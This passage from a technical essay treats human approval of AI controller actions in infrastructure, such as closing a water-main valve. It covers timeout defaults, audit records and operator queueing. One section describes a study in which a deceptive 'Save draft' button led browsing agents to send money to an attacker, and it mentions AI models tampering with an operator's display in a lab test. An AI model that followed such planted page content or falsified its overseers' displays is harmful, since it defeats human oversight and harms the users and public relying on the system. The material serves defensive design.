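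Zhang and colleagues also make each approval valid only once, and it stays used even if the system crashes after claiming it. Otherwise, a program that doesn't receive the reply to a command might send the command again. Repeating an order to close a valve does no harm, but repeating an order to raise a pump's speed by 5% raises it twice. Engineers can reduce that risk by specifying the final speed instead of an increase.

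**Re-evaluation at execution.** A list of conditions can omit the one that changes, so the system should also repeat the whole check just before it acts. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes software that sits between AI agents and their tools and permits, denies or defers each action. When a person approves a deferred action, the software records the approval as part of the current state and evaluates the action again to decide whether to release it. In the power example, the software would include the loss of line B in the second evaluation, find 150 megawatts on a line rated for 80, and deny the action.

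In Fatmi's tests, the software rejected all 10,000 attempts to reuse an old permission for a different action and all 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy. Its decisions took less than 10 milliseconds in 95% of cases. He ran the tests on one workstation, with tools such as email and databases. A grid calculation would take longer. The guarantee also holds only if the equipment rejects any command without a valid permission.

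### Why a gap always remains

Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, argues that another check cannot remove the risk that conditions change before a system acts. He calls a system atomic if it checks and acts in one indivisible step, and split if anything can happen in between. In his proof, a split system checks an action and finds it acceptable, an outside event then makes the action unacceptable, and the system acts anyway. A second check can be made closer to the action, but an event can still occur between them.

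Fernandez extends the argument to systems that defer to a supervisor. The equipment may change while the request waits, so the supervisor has to judge its current state rather than the state that prompted the request. The state can then change again after the supervisor answers. In his analysis, deferral moves the problem to the supervisor's decision without removing it. An acknowledgement loop is a deferral of this kind, and because a person usually takes much longer to answer than a program, the loop adds a long delay during which the equipment can change.

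In software, a lock can close the gap by preventing any other change to a record until the action is complete. A lock on a power grid could hold back other commands, but it could not stop a tree from falling on a line. The proof assumes that such events can happen at any moment, and Fernandez accepts that if they happen at random, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. This version of his result is the useful one for physical equipment. If an event that would invalidate the approval happens once an hour on average, the chance of it happening during a 45-second gap is 1.2%. Shortening the gap to a tenth of a second reduces the chance to about 0.003%.

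The model also treats an action as instantaneous, which is nearly true of a breaker but not of a large valve. If the water main's valve takes ten minutes to close, the controller must keep checking the conditions while the valve moves, and stop it if they no longer hold.

### What the request must show

The controller sends its request at 2:09. It should contain everything the operator needs to judge the closure without searching through other screens:

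| Part of the request | Water-main example |
|---|---|
| Action | Close valve 17 from fully open to fully closed, over ten minutes |
| Reason | Suspected burst downstream of the valve |
| Evidence and its age | Two sensors at 4.3 bar, 1 minute old; third sensor silent for 21 minutes; 50 litres a second missing, 1 minute old; no information on hydrants |
| Predicted effect | Leak stops; hospital loses mains pressure and has about two hours of stored water |
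| Deadline | 2:25 |
| Effect of doing nothing | Leak continues at about 3,000 litres a minute and may undermine the road |
| Way to undo it | Reopen slowly to avoid a pressure surge; flushing and tests may take hours |

The request should show the age of each reading beside its value. Without it, the third sensor's old value of 5.0 bar would look like evidence against a burst. The request should also list what information the controller lacks. For example, "No information on hydrants" gives the operator a reason to call the fire service.

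The predicted effect comes from the simulation, and the operator should be able to see the other options it tested. The operator should also see the effect of doing nothing, because refusal can otherwise look like the safe choice. The deadline should be a clock time, since "16 minutes remaining" misleads anyone who reads it on a frozen screen or a printout. Each request needs a timeout default, which applies if the operator has not answered by the deadline.

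The "way to undo it" should cover restoring the service as well as reopening the valve.

### Describing the actual command

An AI controller could explain why valve 17 should close but prepare a command addressed to valve 71. If the confirmation request repeats the explanation, the operator will approve a command for the wrong valve. The gateway should therefore read the address and position from the outgoing command, look up the valve in the utility's own records, and display the result. Only the reason has to come from the controller, and the screen should label it as such.

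*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) tested this principle on AI agents that use a web browser on a person's behalf. In one test page, a button labelled "Save draft" sent money to an attacker. An ordinary confirmation repeated the label, asking whether to save the draft. The paper's card instead read the recipient and amount from the form the browser was about to submit. It appeared outside the web page, where the page could not alter it, and its default answer was no. The browser then compared the outgoing request with the approved one and stopped it if the recipient or amount had changed.

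The study had 24 scenarios, of which 13 were attacks and 11 were legitimate tasks. The main results come from 293 trials with five language models:

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Ordinary | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

The ordinary confirmation barely helped because it showed the user the attacker's description of the action. The card stopped every attack with almost no loss of useful work.

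However, a program simulated the user, and it refused every action that the card marked as high risk. The 0% therefore shows that the card revealed the attacks to a user who always heeds its warnings, but a real operator may confirm without reading them.

The figures also carry over poorly to physical plant for other reasons. The card marked an action as high risk mainly when the user's instructions did not include its recipient or amount, or when the user had not asked for any such action. A water controller makes its own proposals, so there is often no instruction to compare them with. A web form also contains most of what the user needs to know, such as who gets the money and how much. A valve command contains an address and a position, but its effect on the hospital depends on the surrounding pipes. The gateway needs a map and a model to estimate that effect, and either may be wrong.

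The principle carries over well. A request built from the actual command would expose the confusion between valves 17 and 71, and comparing the approved command with the one being sent would catch a change made after approval. But if the controller has chosen the wrong valve, an accurate description of the command will not reveal the mistake, and the operator has to find it in the evidence. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes a laboratory test in which AI models tampered with the operator's display. If that happens, even a confirmation given in good faith is worthless.

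### Two-person confirmation

For the most serious actions, a utility can require two people to confirm. An attacker then cannot move the valve with one stolen smart card, and a mistake goes through only if both people miss it.

The benefit of having a second person confirm an action depends on how independently the two people work. If each catches half of the controller's mistakes and they judge separately, together they catch 75%. If the second person copies the first half the time, the figure falls to 62.5%. Both should see the original evidence, and neither should see the other's answer first. Having different information helps further. A technician standing at the valve can see whether water is coming up through the road, which a second person in the control room cannot.

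A second review also takes time. In the earlier arithmetic for this valve, waiting for one person who catches half the mistakes prevented an average of 10 units of harm per proposal and caused 4. Adding a second person who raises the catch rate to 75% prevents another 5 units. If the second review doubles the delay, it also causes another 4, so it is barely worthwhile. If the catch rate rises only to 62.5%, the second review prevents just 2.5 more units and does more harm than good. Having both people review at the same time avoids much of the extra delay and makes it harder for one to copy the other.

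Requiring two confirmations also makes it more likely that a necessary action will be blocked. If each person independently refuses or misses one sound proposal in ten, the pair will block 19% of them. The utility should therefore require two confirmations only when a second person is reliably on duty, and should let either person refuse or stop the action alone.

For this check, the gateway has to collect both signatures first and then send the whole select-before-operate sequence itself. One person cannot send the select and another the operate, because WinCC OA's manual requires every request in a sequence to carry the same originator.

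### The audit record

After a wrong closure, investigators need to know what the operator saw, which may differ from what the sensors later showed. The record should contain the request exactly as it appeared on the screen, each reading with its age, the signed answer and its time, the result of the final check, the command and the measured outcome. It should also identify the credential that signed the confirmation, since any program could have set the command's origin label.

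IEC 61850 supplies part of this through service tracking, in which the device reports what it did with each command and why. In Corna and Oliveira's tests, the reason given was "blocked by hierarchy" for a command from the wrong location and "no access authority" for one from an unidentified sender. Such reasons help engineers distinguish a wrongly set switch from a possible intruder. But the device has no record of the proposal or the person who approved it, so the gateway has to record both and link them to the device's report.

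The outcome needs more values than "success" and "failure". Zhang and colleagues use three: the outcome matches the approval, differs from it, or cannot be established by the system. If the connection fails just after the gateway sends Operate, the valve may or may not be closing. The record should mark the outcome as unknown, and the gateway should read the valve's position before anyone sends another command.

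Fatmi's software keeps a tamper-evident log, as Rafy's grid monitor does, and stores enough about each action to re-evaluate it under different rules. A utility considering stricter rules for closing large valves could run the past year's proposals through them and count how many justified closures the new rules would have blocked.

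## What happens when nobody answers

At 2:09 the controller requested permission to close valve 17, with a deadline of 2:25. If nobody has answered by then, the timeout default determines what the valve does. The operator may be busy with a failed pump across the city or may have collapsed at the desk, or the request may never have appeared on the screen. Engineers have to choose the default in advance, without knowing why the operator will be silent or whether the pipe will have burst.

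### Six possible defaults

| Timeout default | Effect in the water-main case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action | The proposal lapses and ordinary control continues | A real burst keeps running |
| Hold the present setting | The valve and pumps stay exactly as they are | The pumps cannot follow changes in demand |
| Move to a safe state | Unclear, since neither valve position is safe | Some processes have no safe state |
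| Hand over to conventional automation | Pressure regulators run the pumps and the valve stays open | The regulators may pump more water into the break |
| Pass the request to another person | The duty manager's telephone rings | The duty manager may not answer either |
| Act anyway | The valve closes | The hospital loses its supply without anyone's agreement |

Refusing and holding have the same effect on a stationary valve, but not on a pump. If the controller proposes a higher speed and the default is to refuse, the pump keeps following its ordinary pressure control. If the default is to hold, the pump stays at its current speed and may overfill a tank when demand drops.

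Passing an unanswered request to another person makes it less likely that nobody responds, unless a single failure, such as a telephone network outage, cuts off everyone on the list. The system still needs a default for when the last person doesn't answer.

If the system acts when a request goes unanswered, it no longer needs the operator's approval, and the operator has only a limited time to veto the action. That may be the right choice, but the utility has to tell its operators. An operator who believes the system won't act without approval will think it harmless to leave a request until later.

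### Why specifications for AI agents prefer refusal

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies software that intercepts an AI agent's actions before they reach other systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* describes the industry working group now developing the specification.

The software can allow, deny or modify an action, or hold it in one of two ways. It can send the action to a person for approval, or defer the action because it lacks the information to decide. It must defer an action when a rule refers to a fact it does not yet have, or when two rules of equal priority conflict. Both kinds of hold need a time limit. Errico recommends denying an action if the request for approval times out. If a deferral times out, the software must deny the action by default and must never allow it because time has run out.

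Under the specification, if an action needs the result of a deferred action, the software must defer it too, but unrelated actions should go ahead. When too many actions are on hold at once, the software must deny new ones.

Other designs for AI agents mostly take a similar approach. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), an individual's draft that no standards body has adopted, gives every approval request a deadline, after which the request expires and a late approval has no effect. According to the *Approvals And Interrupts Guide* for Agent Session Manager, a software library, an unanswered request is denied with the reason "timeout". The library then deletes its record of the request, so a late answer has no request to apply to. The water utility should do the same, and an operator who confirms at 2:40 should get a fresh request with new readings.

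*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) has different rules for different kinds of waiting. When the software sends a decision to a person, the agent waits for the response, and the definition includes no timeout. When the software defers an action, it evaluates the action again at the deadline. When it pauses the agent until a condition is met, the agent resumes once the condition is met or an optional timeout elapses. A controller waiting for a sensor check could therefore continue without it. Later checks might still stop the action, but an engineer who used this kind of pause for a valve would need to make sure that they did.

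Refusal suits software because waiting usually does little harm. Errico's examples include deleting a production database and emailing customer records to an outside address. Somebody can still approve the email in the morning, but nobody can recall it once it has been sent. The argument is weaker for another of his examples, an agent's request to replace a system's credentials outside the usual maintenance hours. If a thief has the old credentials, the thief can keep using them until somebody approves the request.

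Office software can also time requests in ways that would be dangerous in a control room. One Identity's access-management software lets customers choose whether an unanswered approval step is granted or denied. It accounts for the approver's working hours when calculating the time limit, and by default it checks for expired requests only every 30 minutes. With those settings, the 16 minutes allowed for valve 17 might not start until the office opened.

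### What refusal does to a physical process

In a physical process, refusing to act can do far more harm. If the system doesn't sound a fire alarm, people stay asleep while the fire grows. If it doesn't open a drainage gate, water keeps rising behind the gate.

The effect of a refusal also depends on how the engineers frame the request. If the controller requested permission to *keep supplying* a pipe that had probably burst, the same default would close the valve. Specifying "deny on timeout" therefore doesn't determine what the equipment will do.

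The limit on deferred actions could also block an urgent action. Denying a fifty-first action is prudent in an office, where an agent with fifty on hold has probably malfunctioned. But in a water network, a storm can leave fifty sound proposals on hold, and the fifty-first may be the urgent one. A utility that adopted this part of the specification would need to exempt actions that protect people, or count them separately.

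### Fire alarms that sound unless somebody stops them

US fire codes include a design in which the system acts if nobody responds. NFPA 72, the National Fire Protection Association's alarm code, normally requires a building's alarms to start within 10 seconds of detection, according to NFPA Journal (2022). But evacuating a large building is disruptive, and many signals come from burnt toast or dust. The code therefore permits a "positive alarm sequence", which gives trained staff a short time to investigate first.

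Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *An overview of fire alarm notification strategies* describes a sequence that gives staff 15 seconds to acknowledge a detector's signal at the control panel. If nobody does, the building's alarms sound. Once someone acknowledges the signal, staff have up to 180 seconds to investigate and reset the system. The alarms sound immediately if they don't reset it in time or if a second detector activates first. The two time limits have not changed since at least 2012, and ICC's *NFPA 72, National Fire Alarm and Signaling Code, 2025 Edition* lists the 2025 edition as the newest.

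If nobody is at the panel, the sequence delays the alarm by only 15 seconds. The longest delay, 195 seconds, occurs when somebody acknowledges the signal and then fails to deal with it. Acknowledging the signal allows time for an investigation but can't cancel the alarm. If a guard presses the button and is then called away, the alarm still sounds when the second timer runs out.

Electrical Contractor's *Purposefully Delayed Fire Alarm Notification* calls the sequence "semidelayed" because the alarms sound automatically if there is no proper response. The local authority must approve its use. The building also needs qualified staff, which many buildings don't have at all hours. Consulting-Specifying Engineer warns that the risks of the delay may outweigh its benefits unless the building has other protection, such as sprinklers and fire-resistant construction.

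The article also advises against combining features that each delay the alarm. Some smoke detectors wait up to a minute to check whether the smoke persists before they send a signal. Adding this wait to the positive alarm sequence could delay the alarm by more than four minutes. The water controller has the same problem, because a sensor rule that waits two minutes before it triggers leaves less time for an answer.

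In a related design, the presignal feature, the first signal sounds only in a staffed place such as a control room, and the rest of the building hears nothing until somebody there starts the alarm manually. An unanswered signal therefore has the same effect as a refusal to start the alarm. NFPA 101, a separate code on the safety of people in buildings, does not permit this feature in its chapters on new buildings, though some chapters on existing buildings still allow it.

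### Trains that brake unless the driver responds

British railways have used the Automatic Warning System since the 1950s. A magnet between the rails, usually about 180 metres before a signal, activates equipment in the driver's cab. If the signal is green, the driver hears a bell or a similar tone. If it is yellow or red, a horn sounds, and the driver has to press a button within two or three seconds or the brakes come on. After the driver presses the button, a disc in the cab turns yellow and black as a reminder of the warning.

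Braking is a good timeout default because a stopped train is usually safe. The system protects passengers well if the driver has fainted, but much less well if the driver presses the button without taking in the signal. The horn sounds the same for yellow ("prepare to stop") as for red. A driver who follows other trains through a busy area may silence it dozens of times in a shift, and accident investigators have long recognised that pressing the button can become a reflex.

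In October 1999 a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided almost head-on with an express, killing 31 people. The driver had acknowledged the warning, so the warning system did not brake the train. Britain has since fitted many signals with a second system, the Train Protection and Warning System, which brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, even if the driver has acknowledged the warning.

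Pressing the button acknowledges the alarm, but it also acts as a confirmation because it lets the train continue. A timeout default takes effect only when the person doesn't respond, so it can't protect against a careless response. A hazard as serious as a red signal therefore also needs automatic protection.

### A rule for choosing the default

Fire alarms and train brakes act on silence because waiting could be far worse than acting needlessly. To state this as a rule, let *p* now be the probability that the hazard is real. Let *L*(wait) be the loss from waiting if it is real, and *L*(needless) the loss from acting if it is not. On average, waiting then costs *p* × *L*(wait) and acting costs (1 − *p*) × *L*(needless). The system should act on timeout when

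*p* × *L*(wait) > (1 − *p*) × *L*(needless).

Suppose the hazard is real one time in ten, waiting when it is real causes 100 units of harm, and acting when it is not causes 5. Waiting then causes 0.1 × 100 = 10 units of harm on average, and acting causes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The system should act, even though the action will be needless nine times out of ten.

The probability at which the two sides are equal is

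*p* = *L*(needless) / (*L*(needless) + *L*(wait)).

Here that is 5/105, or about 4.8%. For an email containing customer records, the losses might be reversed, with a loss of 1 for a late message and 100 for a wrongly sent one. The agent would then have to be 99% sure before sending the email without an answer, so a fixed rule of refusal is sensible.

*L*(wait) should include only the harm that acting at the deadline would still prevent. Water that has already escaped by the 2:25 deadline doesn't count. If another engineer will arrive at 2:45, the loss from waiting is 20 minutes of damage, not a whole night's.

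The silence may itself be evidence about the hazard. Suppose that a real emergency keeps operators so busy that they miss 40% of requests, but that they miss only 10% on ordinary nights. If the probability of a real hazard was 10% before the request, silence raises it to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 31%.

Silence can also be evidence that a request is false. If operators tend to ignore requests they know come from a faulty sensor, they may leave 40% of false requests and 10% of real ones unanswered. Silence then lowers the probability that the request is real to 2.7%, which is below the 4.8% break-even point, so the system should not act. A utility can work out which pattern applies only if it records unanswered requests and whether each one turned out to be real.

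### Where the rule fails

Engineers often don't know *p*, but they may not need an exact figure. In the example, the default is the same for any *p* between 10% and 50%, so they can choose it if they are confident that *p* lies in that range. If *p* could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the range includes the break-even point and the rule doesn't determine the default. Engineers can then reasonably prefer whichever option the operator can undo more easily.

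Irreversible losses are a harder problem, because the rule treats a small chance of a death as interchangeable with a large number of minor inconveniences. Saha avoids this trade-off by requiring that software never take an irreversible action on its own authority. But doing nothing can also cause irreversible harm, such as a road collapsing under a bus. When every option could cause irreversible harm, people with the authority to accept that risk have to choose the default beforehand rather than leave it to a formula.

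The rule can also lead to a dangerous default if an attacker can cause the silence. If the default is to close the valve, an attacker who can forge a few pressure readings and keep the operator from answering can cut off the hospital without obtaining the operator's smart card. The same attacker gains little from a default of leaving the valve open, unless they also break the pipe. An estimate of *p* from past bursts doesn't account for this, because the attacker chooses when the false evidence appears.

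An attacker can cause silence by flooding the operator with requests. Saha recommends limiting how many requests an agent may send and letting old ones expire. Expiry is a sound defence if the system treats an expired request as refused, but if the system treats it as approved, each expiry carries out part of the attack. A system that acts on silence should therefore first require evidence that an attacker could not forge by the same route, such as a reading from a flow meter with its own connection.

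The system should also distinguish an operator who doesn't answer from a request that never arrived. The operator's console can send a short signal every few seconds to show that it is working and connected. If the signal stops, communications have failed, and the controller needs a separate default for that case. Saha's draft lists three defaults for software that loses contact with the program that authorises its actions. The software can do nothing, carry out only low-risk actions from a stored list, or act as if it had permission. The draft recommends the first, forbids making the third the default, and requires every organisation to choose explicitly. For a water network, the second is often better. The controller could continue to make small adjustments to the pumps within pre-approved limits and leave the large valves where they were.

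### The default for the water main

In the earlier arithmetic for valve 17, one in five proposals to close it is wrong, and a wrong closure causes 100 units of harm. Suppose also that if the pipe has burst, leaving the valve open after 2:25 causes another 30 units before anyone responds. The rule seems to favour closing the valve, because waiting causes 0.8 × 30 = 24 units of harm on average and closing causes 0.2 × 100 = 20.

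But the rule assumes that acting does harm only when the hazard is not real. Closing the valve cuts off the hospital's mains supply whether or not the pipe has burst. An operator who confirmed the closure would have warned the hospital first and perhaps arranged a tanker. After a timeout nobody has done either, so the closure could cause the full 100 units of harm in both cases. The comparison is then 24 units for leaving the valve open against 100 for closing it, so the valve should stay open.

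In the simulation, partial closure reduced the leak by about a quarter. If the damage fell in proportion, a real burst would cause about 23 units of damage instead of 30. Low pressure in the hospital adds an assumed 2 units, whether or not the pipe has burst. A fourth option is full closure under an agreement with the hospital, similar to the advance arrangements that US pipeline rules allow for leaving a valve open. The hospital would accept two hours on its own tank, and the controller would automatically warn the hospital before the valve moved. With this agreement, the assumed harm from closure falls to 10 units.

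| Default at 2:25 | Harm if the pipe has burst | Harm if it has not | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the valve open | 30 | 0 | 24 |
| Partly close it | 25 | 2 | 20 |
| Close it fully without warning | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Close it fully under an agreement | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Partial closure is slightly better than leaving the valve open, but only while the harm to the hospital stays low. If the hospital's gauge showed that the pressure would fall below the hospital's minimum, as in the earlier example, and the harm to the hospital were 15 units instead of 2, the average for partial closure would rise to 33. The utility should use partial closure as the default only if the controller can read that gauge continuously, so that the valve can close in small steps and stop before the pressure reaches the minimum. Otherwise, leaving the valve open is the better default.

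The agreement makes a much larger difference, and it requires only a conversation with the hospital months earlier, with no change to how the software makes decisions. If the valve began to close at 2:25, it would be shut by 2:35, five minutes before the road gives way in the earlier timeline. The hospital's tank would then last until 4:35, so the controller would immediately have to send a new request about restoring the supply, with its own deadline and default. Reopening the valve without an answer would restart the leak, so the utility needs to reach somebody by 4:35.

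The utility could also borrow the two timers from the fire code. The operator would have two minutes to acknowledge the request. Acknowledging it would show that someone had seen it but would not authorise anything. If nobody acknowledged it by 2:11, the controller would call the duty manager, who would still have 14 minutes to decide. If the operator acknowledged it but then made no decision, the 2:25 deadline would still apply. New evidence could shorten the wait, as a second smoke detector does. If the missing flow jumped from 50 litres a second to 80, the controller should bring the deadline forward and tell the operator why.

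## Keeping the response fast enough

The 2:25 deadline for valve 17 leaves time for the remaining steps before the road gives way at 2:40. The full response takes 35 of the 40 minutes available, including sixteen for the operator to answer. A larger break could leave far less time, and the operator may be handling other requests when this one arrives.

### The time budget

A response works only if

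*t*(detect) + *t*(check) + *t*(wait) + *t*(decide) + *t*(send) + *t*(move) < process safety time.

The wait lasts from the request's arrival until the operator starts looking at it, and the decision follows. Sending a command over a working link usually takes a second or two at most. Some processes keep getting worse for a while after the equipment has moved, and engineers have to add that delay to the left-hand side.

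Suppose on another night the main splits along its length, and the road can give way after only ten minutes. The pressure falls so fast that the sensors detect the break within a minute. By now the utility has a faster simulation and a new drive that closes valve 17 in two minutes. Its engineers chose that closing time after calculating that the pressure surge would be acceptable.

| Step | First break | Larger break |
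|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | 6 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Simulate the closure and send the request | 3 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Wait for the operator and get a decision | 16 minutes | 410 seconds |
| Send the command and close the valve | 10 minutes | 120 seconds |
| Margin | 5 minutes | None |
| Process safety time | 40 minutes | 600 seconds |

In 410 seconds, a little under seven minutes, the operator can read the request and perhaps make one short telephone call.

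Slow checks reduce the operator's time to respond. A check as long as the 118-second decisions in the OperAItor experiments would leave the water operator 302 seconds. In *SARC*, a proposed framework for controlling AI agents while they run, Besanson (2026) advises against checks that call a second language model. A call to a strong model can take tens of seconds, and the answer may vary between calls. He recommends fixed rules that software can evaluate in milliseconds.

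A time budget is also a better basis for skipping approval than the exception in SB 833, which depended on disruption to the AI system.

### How long requests wait

Besanson treats requests to operators as a queue. Let *λ* be the average number of requests that arrive each second, *μ* the number that one operator can answer each second, and *c* the number of operators on duty. The average wait before an operator starts on a request is

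*W* = *P*(wait) / (*cμ* − *λ*),

where *P*(wait) is the probability that a new request finds every operator busy. Besanson's condition is that *W* must be shorter than the "reversibility window", the time within which the action can be undone without mounting cost. His worked example is a purchase order of €50,000 or more, which the software holds for up to 600 seconds and then refuses if nobody has answered. For the burst main, the relevant limit is the 410 seconds left in the budget.

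With one operator, *P*(wait) equals *λ*/*μ*, the share of time the operator is busy. The formula for *W* gives only an average, but the same assumptions also give the probability that waiting and deciding together take longer than a time *t*:

exp[−(*μ* − *λ*) × *t*].

Suppose the operator needs two minutes per request on average, so *μ* is 1/120. If one request arrives every five minutes, *λ* is 1/300 and the difference is 0.005. The probability of a response taking longer than 410 seconds is then exp(−2.05), or about 13%. If two requests arrive every five minutes, it rises to about 51%. The table also shows the effect of the operator working faster or a colleague helping.

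| Requests every five minutes | Operators | Average review | Average wait before review | Answers that miss 410 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 120 seconds | 80 seconds | 13% |
| 2 | 1 | 120 seconds | 480 seconds | 51% |
| 2 | 1 | 90 seconds | 135 seconds | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 120 seconds | 23 seconds | 5% |

Doubling the requests makes the average wait six times as long, because the operator is then busy 80% of the time and rarely has a gap in which to catch up. For the same reason, cutting the average review by 30 seconds removes about two-thirds of the late answers. Putting the evidence for each request on one screen could save that much time, but there is no benefit if the operator saves it by reading less carefully.

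Besanson's condition is too weak for a hazard like this one. If requests arrived often enough to bring the average wait to 410 seconds, the most he allows, about 46% of answers would be late. A utility should instead limit the share of late answers. To keep that share to 5%, a single operator could accept only about one request every 16 minutes.

These figures assume that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, and that the operator reviews them in the order they arrive. They also assume that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, and that the rates stay steady long enough for the queue to settle.

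Random arrival is the least realistic assumption, because one fault often sets off many alarms. *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a white paper from the safety consultancy exida, reports that operators at the Milford Haven refinery received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994. No utility could afford enough year-round staff to handle confirmation requests at that rate. Even one request every five minutes is a substantial load, because it matches the highest average alarm rate considered manageable under ISA-18.2, an industry standard for alarm systems, and judging a proposal usually takes more work than reading an alarm.

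The exponential assumption is probably too pessimistic. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average waits for a single operator would be half as long.

Changing the order of the queue may help most. If a rare, urgent request could interrupt whatever the operator was reviewing, other requests would hardly delay the answer for the burst main. About 3% of answers would still be late, because some reviews alone take longer than 410 seconds. As with the tiers, fixed rules outside the learned model should set the order according to the process safety time of each kind of fault.

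Besanson lists other remedies for a slow queue, including adding operators and blocking the action outright. Another is to escalate earlier, which gives each request more time but, as he acknowledges, also produces more requests. False triggers also lengthen the queue by adding requests.

Besanson also argues that software that halves the number of requests helps an overloaded queue more than additional operators do. In the water example, a second operator helps more, reducing late answers to 5%, while halving the requests reduces them to 13%. The software may still be the better choice if it costs much less than another salary on every shift. Besanson tested his framework on a simulated purchasing task without human operators, so his results cannot establish which option helps more.

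### When process plants count on an operator

Engineers at process plants have long had to estimate how often a person will act in time. In a layer of protection analysis, they multiply the expected frequency of a fault by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. exida gives the example of a plant that loses its cooling water once every two years:

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.000021 fires a year.

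The factors after the first are the probabilities that the plant's design does not contain the problem, the operator does not respond correctly in time, the relief valve fails, and the released material ignites. If the operator has too little time to respond, the operator's probability of failure rises from 0.2 to 1, and the expected frequency of fires is five times as high.

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for British safety inspectors, classes an alarm as "low integrity" if the company claims no more than the usual tenfold reduction in risk from it. If the company claims more, HSE treats the sensor, alarm, operator and equipment together as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet a stricter standard. exida's table allows a 99% success rate for a small set of thoroughly drilled responses, but exida says plants rarely achieve it.

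*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) sets out what a company must do to claim even the tenfold credit. The company must give operators initial training, regular practice and written guidance for the response, and keep records showing that they succeed at least nine times in ten. Auditors then check the records.

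The operator's response must also be independent of whatever caused the fault. If the operator's own mistake caused it, the safety analysis can't count the operator's correction as a safeguard, because the fatigue or distraction behind the mistake may still be present. An alarm from the ordinary control system doesn't count as a separate safeguard if the analysis already relies on that system. A confirmation request has the same problem when the danger is a bad proposal from the AI controller, because the operator may have little evidence except what the controller supplies.

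Under the standard method, Bridges and colleagues give no credit for a response that requires the operator to diagnose a novel fault. Yet novel faults are among the cases where a learned controller is most likely to need help.

The other condition is enough time to respond. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) gives 20 minutes as the usual minimum for detecting the fault, diagnosing it and completing the response. Some companies accept ten or five minutes if everything happens in the control room. exida mentions a company that gives no credit for operator response when the process safety time is below ten minutes.

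Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, used a minimum of 20 to 30 minutes, which they took from EEMUA's alarm guide. They estimated the time from an alarm to the hazardous event as

(value at the hazard − value at the alarm) / rate of change,

and then checked the result in a dynamic simulation. In one case, a compressor's alarm sounded at 80 °C and its limit was 120 °C. If the temperature rose by 8 °C a minute, an invented rate, the operator would have five minutes. They simulated this fault, a pressure rise and a falling liquid level in a planned chemical plant. All three developed too quickly for an operator's response to count as protection.

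Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, prefers an allowed response time of no more than half the process safety time. The allowed time should also exceed ten minutes for work in the field and five for work done entirely from the control room. The larger break fails this test because half of its 600 seconds is exactly five minutes, which does not exceed either minimum. The first break passes only with an earlier deadline. If the response is allowed 20 minutes from detection at 2:06, the valve must be shut by 2:26, so the operator has to answer by 2:16 instead of 2:25.

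Drills provide some evidence of how fast operators respond to alarms. At chemical plants in the United States, Canada and Malaysia, supervisors gave randomly chosen operators a card describing an alarm and timed the response.

| Plant | Alarms tested | Drills | Average response | Time allowed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | 18 | 2.2 to 2.3 minutes | 10 minutes | 0 |
| Canada | 4 | 20 | 4.9 to 6.3 minutes | 15 or 30 minutes | 0 |
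| Malaysia | 6 | 60 | 4.9 to 7.0 minutes | 15 minutes | 0 |

Bridges and colleagues report that the sites then considered it enough to test a sample of similar responses. Five drills are weak evidence for any single alarm, because operators who fail one time in ten would still get through all five without a failure 59% of the time. The 98 drills together are stronger evidence and, if they are comparable, suggest a failure rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

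However, the drills did not test whether operators would notice the alarm, because the supervisor handed them the card. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* also recommends doubling the measured error rate to allow for the stress of a real event. The card described a known alarm with a rehearsed response, whereas the water operator has to judge whether a proposal is right. But the drill times included going out to the equipment, which the water operator doesn't have to do.

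In an example from the same paper, an operator responds to an overheating chemical tank by asking a colleague in the field to spray it with water. The estimated failure rate is 4.7%, but it falls to 0.5% if the operator can start the spray from the control room and watch it on a camera. Both estimates use multipliers based partly on expert judgement, but they support having one person receive the request, answer it and see the result.

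### Pre-approved limits

The easiest way to shorten the queue is to send operators fewer requests. When an action falls within limits the operator has already approved, the controller acts immediately, without a new request.

Cooling control in Google's data centres is an early example that uses a learned model. At first the AI only recommended settings, but operators found that checking and applying them took too much effort. In August 2018 Google and its sister company DeepMind announced that an AI system was adjusting the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose among those that met the safety limits. The local control system checked each instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could switch the AI off at any time and return to conventional control.

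Google reported average energy savings of about 30% and said it had deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range. This arrangement suits cooling because temperatures in a large building change slowly enough for the local controller to correct a poor setting, and a slightly inefficient setting does little harm.

In 2025, Zhan and colleagues described a controller that adjusted the fans and water valves of air-cooling units in a commercial data centre without needing approval for each change. It had learned from past operating records. In about 2,000 hours of tests, they reported energy savings of 14% to 21% and no violations of the temperature limits.

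Besides limiting each action, a water utility should limit the total change over an hour and the resulting pressure. If a controller may raise a pump's speed by 2% every five minutes, twelve permitted steps will raise it by 27% in an hour. The utility should also test combinations of settings, since a pump speed and a valve position that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

### Arming a response in advance

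An operator can approve some severe actions before the fault occurs. Power companies do this with remedial action schemes. For example, engineers might calculate that losing a certain heavily loaded line would overload neighbouring lines unless a particular generator disconnected within a fraction of a second. A control-room operator arms the scheme when the load gets high enough. If the line then fails, the scheme disconnects the generator without further approval.

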